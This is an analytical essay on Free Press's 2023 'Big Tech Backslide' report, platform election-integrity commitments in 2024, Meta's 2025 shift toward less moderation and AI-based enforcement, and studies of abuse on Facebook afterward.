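*Don't Panic Yet*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, compared predictions of a "tech-enabled Armageddon" with the elections of 2023 and 2024 and sided with the skeptics. That seems right for 2024. There is reasonably strong evidence that AI content was uncommon, but the evidence that it had little effect is mainly that nobody has demonstrated an effect.

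These findings may not hold for later elections, since the tools have become better and cheaper. The Social Science Research Council study also discussed possible harms from the 2026 midterms onward. If campaigns pay to circulate more AI-made ads, the most relevant of Free Press's 2023 warnings may be the one about platforms' "permissive approach" to political advertising, even though it did not mention AI. A platform can ask advertisers about AI and label an ad before anyone sees it, whereas it usually has to find a fake among ordinary posts before it can act.

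### Automated moderation as a substitute for staff

In a part of the report headed "AI to the rescue?", Benavidez doubted that automated moderation could make up for the people the companies had dismissed. Platforms had already relied more heavily on automation in 2020, when the pandemic suddenly reduced the number of human moderators. EFF, a digital-rights group, considered the result a step backward for transparency, free expression and users' ability to challenge a decision. EFF was worried about software removing legitimate posts and Benavidez was more concerned about harmful ones staying up, but an automated system can make both mistakes at once.

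Software is good at recognizing material that a company has already judged. For example, it can block new copies of a mass shooting video without a moderator having to watch it again. Users post more than 20 million videos a day on YouTube, according to The Star's *AI is replacing online moderators, but it's bad at the job* (2025), and no company could hire enough people to watch them all.

Companies have since begun to give AI the harder task of interpreting unfamiliar posts. Meta claimed in 2025 that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, were performing better than humans in "select policy areas". Connecticut Public's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025) reported that the company also used them to clear posts it was "highly confident" broke no rules, which left reviewers more time for doubtful ones. This is a sensible division of labor, but Meta did not identify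 the policy areas, so its claim is little help in judging how well the models handle false claims about voting. Meta had also narrowed its rules in January 2025, which left its systems fewer kinds of post to remove and therefore fewer chances to remove one wrongly.

Moderators were much less impressed. Bloomberg interviewed 13 of them for the article in The Star, and 12 said that the AI tools they had to use made their work harder. Zhanerke Kadenova, who works for a moderation contractor in Kazakhstan, estimated that the software's suggestions were wrong about 80 percent of the time. "We don't even look at them," she said. Thirteen people are a very small sample, and they have reason to dislike a technology that may replace them, but they compare its suggestions with actual posts all day. They were describing the tools of 2025, and language models have improved a good deal since.

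Meta used AI to assist its moderators and is now using it to replace some of them. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* reported in March 2026 that the company would soon cut back on outside contractors and rely on advanced AI to find and remove posts that broke its rules. Contractors were already losing their jobs, but an insider quoted in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* said the models still removed or hid harmless content and the company had too little oversight for such a rapid change.

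According to The Decoder, Meta's models learn from past decisions by human reviewers. This may work well for spam or nudity, where new cases resemble old ones. It is less suited to elections, when a false story about a county's voting machines can spread in one evening, before reviewers have made any decisions about it for the models to learn from. A model can compare such a story with reliable reports, but on election night those reports may not exist yet.

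Language is another weak point of automated moderation. In 2026 EFF called on companies to audit their automated systems regularly for bias, especially in conflict zones and in languages with little training data. It also wanted human moderators to decide users' appeals promptly. A company that did both could still automate most routine decisions, but it would need enough people who knew those languages to check the software's work and overrule it.

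## The recommendations, and how platforms, the press and free-speech advocates answered

Benavidez ended *Big Tech Backslide* with six requests to social media companies and five to US lawmakers. In its announcement, Free Press asked the companies to:

- rebuild the teams that work on election integrity, trust and safety, and moderation;
- bring back their disinformation policies and moderate violent and false posts more strictly;
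- introduce special measures for the 2024 election before the February primaries;
- apply the same rules to politicians and other "VIP" accounts as to everyone else;
- review political ads more efficiently and in more languages;
- be more open about their practices and regularly give outsiders their core data.

Free Press chose February 2024 as its deadline because it considered that month the start of the presidential primaries, when false claims about candidates or polling places can begin to make people lose their votes. That gave the companies about eight weeks. The deadline was slightly late, since New Hampshire held its primary on 23 January, but Free Press may have been following the Democrats' official calendar, which began with South Carolina on 3 February. Signers of *Tell Big Tech Companies*, a Free Press petition based on the report, also asked the platforms to keep their election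 measures until at least February 2025. Facebook had switched off some of its emergency measures within weeks of the 2020 vote.

Free Press asked lawmakers to limit the data that companies collect and keep, ban algorithmic discrimination, set guardrails for AI, require regular disclosure, let individuals sue, and use the powers of federal agencies and the White House. In her Canadian evidence, published on openparliament.ca, Benavidez said the disclosures would cover viral content, decisions made by AI tools, and political ads that companies showed or took down. She said individuals could sue over violations involving their personal data.

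Her last and most contentious request was for more coordination between government and technology companies, "not less", five months after the judge in Missouri v. Biden had restricted that kind of contact. Officials may know about a foreign influence campaign before a platform does, but they can also use their contact with a company to press it to remove lawful criticism. Requiring officials to disclose their requests would reduce that risk while still letting them warn platforms about foreign campaigns.

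Congress was slow to act on these issues. Benavidez and Karr (2024) noted in *Tracking Platform Integrity on the Eve of the Election* that federal law still did not require platforms to publish data about political ads.

### Press coverage and the figure of 17

The Guardian reported on *Big Tech Backslide* when it came out. Meta and Alphabet did not immediately answer the newspaper's questions, and X sent an automated reply. MediaPost quoted Benavidez at length, especially on Musk, but did not mention the 17 policies or include any response from the companies.

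Other outlets did repeat the number, including Digital Watch, in *Social media giants criticized for weakening safety measures ahead of 2024 elections*, and the Associated Press, in its article on deepfakes. In April 2024 TIME, crediting the figure to Free Press, quoted Mona Shtaya, a campaigner at the advocacy group Digital Action, who said that the three companies had removed 17 policies "in the past year". Some of the changes were about 17 months old by then, so "past year" was wrong for part of the list even if the total was right. None of these articles describes an attempt to check the number against the companies' policies.

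Shtaya was speaking for a coalition of at least 160 rights groups in 55 countries, which had asked the platforms for a separate election plan for each country. She complained that the companies' published plans were vague and did not give the number of moderators for each country, language and dialect. TikTok, Google and Meta referred TIME to statements they had already published. X did not respond.

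### The April 2024 letter

On 9 April 2024, Free Press sent 12 platforms a letter with more than 200 signatories and asked for answers by 22 April. The signatories included individual researchers and journalists as well as groups, although Free Press titled its announcement *More Than 200 Groups Urge Leading Tech Platforms to Implement Election-Integrity Policies* (2024).

Most of the six demands repeated those made in December. The signatories wanted election policies restored, more staff, VIPs treated the same as other users, and greater transparency. Besides AI labels and a ban on deepfake ads, they asked for human review of every political ad. One demand, that platforms limit the spread of flagged election posts before anyone had reviewed them, went further than anything in the earlier announcement. This could slow a false rumor in its first hours, but it would also let people temporarily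 suppress a truthful post by reporting it.

*Democracy Deferred* (Benavidez and González, 2024) counted eight responses from 12 companies, but it counted Instagram separately from Meta and YouTube separately from Google. Combining them gives six letters from ten companies, and the table groups the ratings that way.

| Company | Rating | Main commitments or response |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Partial | Human review of ads; no deepfakes in political ads |
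| Snap | Partial | Human review and fact-checking of every political ad |
| TikTok | Partial | $2 billion for trust and safety; moderation in 50 languages |
| Google and YouTube | Insufficient | Same rules for VIPs; disclosure of AI in some political ads |
| Meta | Insufficient | Same rules for VIPs; no ads that discourage voting |
| Pinterest | Insufficient | No campaign ads; limits on recommending election content |
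| Discord, Rumble, Twitch, X | Fail | No substantive reply |

No company earned the top rating, "adequate". Free Press had organized the letter, set the deadline and graded the answers, as it had in *Empty Promises*, and some of its judgments were debatable. Its *Civil-Society Leaders Assess Big Tech Election-Integrity Efforts in Momentous Election Year* (2024), a summary published on 23 April, credited TikTok with committing to hire more human reviewers, but two days later Benavidez and González wrote that no platform had made such a commitment. TikTok had given them its budget and a trust and safety headcount of 40,000, without earlier figures for comparison.

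Snap's answer is a clearer problem for Free Press. When Free Press (2024) announced the ratings, it quoted Benavidez as saying that none of the platforms had committed to moderating "Big Lie misinformation". But Snap wrote in *Sharing our response to Civil Society Groups on election integrity* (2024) that it bans attempts to delegitimize democratic institutions with false claims about election results, adding, "We don't label it, we don't downrank it; we take it down." That rule appears to cover the claim that the 2020 election was stolen, though Snap didn't mention 2020. In the report itself, Benavidez and González wrote more carefully that no company had "explicitly" made the commitment.

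The larger companies were less specific. Meta promoted what it called the "largest global fact-checking network of any platform", with nearly 100 organizations working in more than 60 languages. It promised to act against lies about upcoming elections but not past ones. YouTube's position was similar. Google's policy on political ads mostly followed local law, so whether advertisers had to disclose their use of AI depended on the country.

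TikTok was the only company to defend treating prominent accounts differently. It cited their role in "civic processes and civil society", although it did not run political ads. Reddit objected to being compared with other platforms because volunteers in its communities do much of the moderation.

Meta was more emphatic with Mark Warner, a Democratic senator who had asked about its election work. "No tech company does or invests more to protect elections online," Meta (2024) told him, citing around 40,000 people in safety and security and more than $20 billion spent since 2016. It had given a similar headcount in 2021, before it laid off some 21,000 employees. If Meta counted the same kinds of jobs both times, the layoffs did not greatly reduce its safety and security workforce. But that workforce handles far more than elections, so Meta could have lost most of its election specialists even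 if the total stayed about the same.

Benavidez and González said they rated promises and did not test enforcement. A "fail" therefore meant only that a company had not replied properly, although there was plenty of other evidence of weaker moderation at X.

### The October 2024 update

Benavidez and Karr contacted the companies again in the last week of the campaign. On 28 October they met representatives of TikTok and X, whose "good-faith intentions" seemed real to them. Meta sent links to its election plans, and YouTube did not answer two messages.

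Free Press judged that TikTok was following its recommendations most closely. TikTok had strengthened its election work and was preparing for attempts at interference. It had also laid off hundreds of moderators that month, but none who handled US election content. X told Free Press that it was preparing for different election scenarios and that it treated VIPs like everyone else. Free Press doubted the claim about VIPs because X showed Musk's posts even to people who did not follow him.

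Their strongest evidence was about advertising. BBC journalists had found hundreds of political ads on Facebook and Instagram promoting the false claim that noncitizens were voting in large numbers. Political advertisers had spent $619 million on Google and Meta between January 2023 and August 2024, and 45 percent of the money came from groups that hid some or all of their donors. Ads from such groups are not necessarily false, but voters have a harder time judging who wants them to believe the ads.

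Benavidez and Karr also criticized Meta for showing users less political content, including useful information about voting. This criticism is somewhat at odds with the demand to limit flagged posts, because a platform that restricts election content to curb falsehoods will usually restrict some accurate posts too. Meta's method was particularly blunt because it reduced the reach of political posts whether or not anyone had questioned their accuracy.

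### The case for moderating less

The companies had reasons for moderating less besides saving money and pleasing Republicans. In June 2023, YouTube ended its ban on videos falsely claiming that widespread fraud occurred in the 2020 election. It conceded that removing them "does curb some misinformation", but gave more weight to political speech because the 2024 campaigns were already under way. Trump was running partly on his claim about 2020, so the ban could affect what a leading candidate said about his own campaign. This is a serious argument, but YouTube's explanation included no evidence that the ban had failed to reduce violence.

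Imran Ahmed, the head of CCDH, called the change "fundamentally dangerous", according to CJR. But Anthony Romero, the director of the American Civil Liberties Union, supported Meta's decision earlier that year to let Trump return.

X told Benavidez and Karr that Community Notes was a sufficient answer to false posts. X publishes a note only when enough users who usually disagree rate it as helpful. This makes it hard for one political side to control the notes, and a note adds information without removing the post. But agreement takes time, and on the most divisive subjects the two sides may never reach it.

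The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2025), a coalition of more than 240 US organizations, cited a false anti-immigrant rumor that an account on X had sent to three million followers. A note correcting it appeared after four days. One case cannot show how long notes usually take, but a four-day delay in the last week of a campaign would make a correction nearly useless.

Meta made the fullest case for moderating less on 7 January 2025. In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, Zuckerberg (2025) said it was time to "get back to our roots around free expression". Meta would replace its US fact-checkers with a system like Community Notes and drop several restrictions on speech about immigration and gender. It would use software to search only for the most serious violations and rely on users to report lesser ones. More than one reviewer would have to agree before Meta removed a post.

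Mistaken removals were central to the argument. Meta said in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had been removing millions of items a day in December 2024, and estimated that one or two in ten were mistakes. At that rate, it was wrongly removing at least hundreds of thousands of items a day. Free Press wanted stricter moderation but said little in its recommendations about people whose legitimate posts were removed.

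The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), which disclosed that Meta had donated to it, welcomed the changes, which it said closely matched proposals it had published in May 2024. It argued that people with different views would be less biased as a group than a few fact-checkers, and that users would trust them more. It also expected fairer rules to keep people from leaving for smaller platforms where nobody challenged them. But it was alarmed by Zuckerberg's plan to work with Trump against foreign censorship, and recalled that it had praised Musk's promises on free speech before criticizing him for breaking them.

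FIRE and Free Press both wanted more transparency. Free Press wanted the law to require disclosure from the companies, whereas FIRE proposed a legal transparency duty for governments that get involved in moderation and wanted platforms to adopt clear rules and appeals voluntarily.

EFF took a position between theirs. It thought Meta could use both fact-checkers and user notes, and called the company's decision to move moderation teams to Texas "more political than practical". It also objected that Meta had loosened its rules selectively, particularly to allow more anti-LGBTQ+ speech. This seems the best criticism of Meta's reasoning, because a company worried about mistaken removals could have improved its appeals and software without changing which insults it allowed.

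Free Press rejected the whole approach. Its policy counsel, Ruddock (2025), wrote in *Mark Zuckerberg and the Internet for Billionaires* that Meta would largely stop moderating anything legal in the United States. That was an exaggeration, since Meta kept removing millions of hateful or harassing posts that US law allows.

### What happened after Meta loosened its rules

Meta reported that it had halved its moderation mistakes by early 2025, while the prevalence of prohibited content, meaning how often users saw it, stayed low and largely unchanged "for most problem areas". According to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*, the company removed 3.4 million items for hateful conduct in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier, and bullying and harassment cases fell from 7.9 million to 5.1 million.

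These numbers are hard to interpret because Meta changed its rules as well as its enforcement. Meta does not count insults it no longer prohibits as hateful conduct, so the prevalence of hateful conduct can remain flat while users see more of what the old rules banned. And a company that removes half as many posts will make fewer wrong removals even if its judgment does not improve.

Three advocacy groups surveyed 7,000 users, mostly women and LGBTQ people, and 72 percent reported seeing more hate against protected groups, according to UltraViolet's *New Report Finds Increase in Harmful Content on Meta Platforms* (2025). More than a quarter said someone had targeted them directly, and 77 percent felt less safe expressing themselves. The last result matters for the free-speech argument because harassment can also silence people.

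But the survey cannot show how much abuse had increased. The groups had no comparable answers from before January 2025, and UltraViolet did not explain in its announcement how the groups found respondents. If many were supporters who had heard about the changes from the groups, they would have been more likely than other users to take part and to notice hateful posts.

For its June 2026 analysis, CCDH used AI models to classify Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of the House of Representatives, half from each party, in the six months before and the six months after Meta's announcement. Abusive comments rose from 24,000 to 78,000, according to Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen After Meta Cuts Back* (2026).

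The total number of comments also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, according to Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. The table adjusts for this by dividing each count by the total.

| Type of comment | Before | After | Before, per 10,000 comments | After, per 10,000 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 8 | 14 |
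| Hateful conduct | 6,900 | More than 30,000 | 31 | 54 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 71 | 71 |
| All abuse | 24,000 | 78,000 | 109 | 139 |

Harassment therefore grew partly because there were more comments. Threats and hateful comments became about 1.7 times as common, a large increase but much less than the fourfold rise in the headlines. The raw counts still matter to the politicians who received the threats. Meta may also be partly responsible for the larger total, because it began recommending more political content in the same period.

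The AI models were about 79 percent accurate when the researchers checked their results by hand. That error rate makes the exact counts unreliable, but it would not by itself create an increase if the models made similar mistakes in both periods. A bigger problem is that Trump returned to office less than two weeks after Meta's announcement, so people may have become angrier with Congress for that reason. The researchers had no similar platform with unchanged rules for comparison.

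The Anti-Defamation League had even less data from before the announcement in its smaller study of comments to 30 Jewish members of Congress, because its sample began on 1 January 2025, only six days earlier.

Some evidence does point to enforcement. Ynet reported that Meta's automatic removals fell from 35 million in the first half of CCDH's study to 17.2 million in the second, while user reports rose only from 3 million to 3.5 million, far too little to offset the drop. Many of the comments CCDH had cited also disappeared shortly before publication, which suggests that they broke Meta's current rules and that Meta had missed them.

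Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct "did not increase throughout 2025", The Star reported. Both findings could be true, since Meta's figure covers its platforms generally and CCDH looked only at comments to politicians. CCDH was also campaigning for Meta to restore its protections, so it had a stake in the result. Its study is fairly good evidence that members of Congress faced more threats and hate, but weaker evidence that Meta's changes caused most of the increase. CCDH did not measure false claims about elections, Benavidez's main concern.

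### Election rules before the 2026 midterms

Meta kept at least one important election rule after January 2025. Answering questions from Congress about misinformation in Spanish that February, Meta (2025) said it would still remove falsehoods that could "interfere with or suppress voting". It also continued to remove misinformation that could cause imminent physical harm. For most other false claims, US users now relied on notes written by other users. Meta's fact-checking program continued abroad, where the news agency AFP was still working for it in 26 languages in June 2026.

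Under these rules, Facebook users could expect Meta to remove a post that gave the wrong election date, but a post claiming that Democrats had stolen the 2020 election would generally get no more than a note. YouTube had made much the same distinction in 2023. But Meta's rule on voting helps only if the company enforces it, and Meta now waits for users to report violations that it considers less severe. If it treats a post giving a false polling place as less severe, it may not remove the post until people have already gone there to vote.
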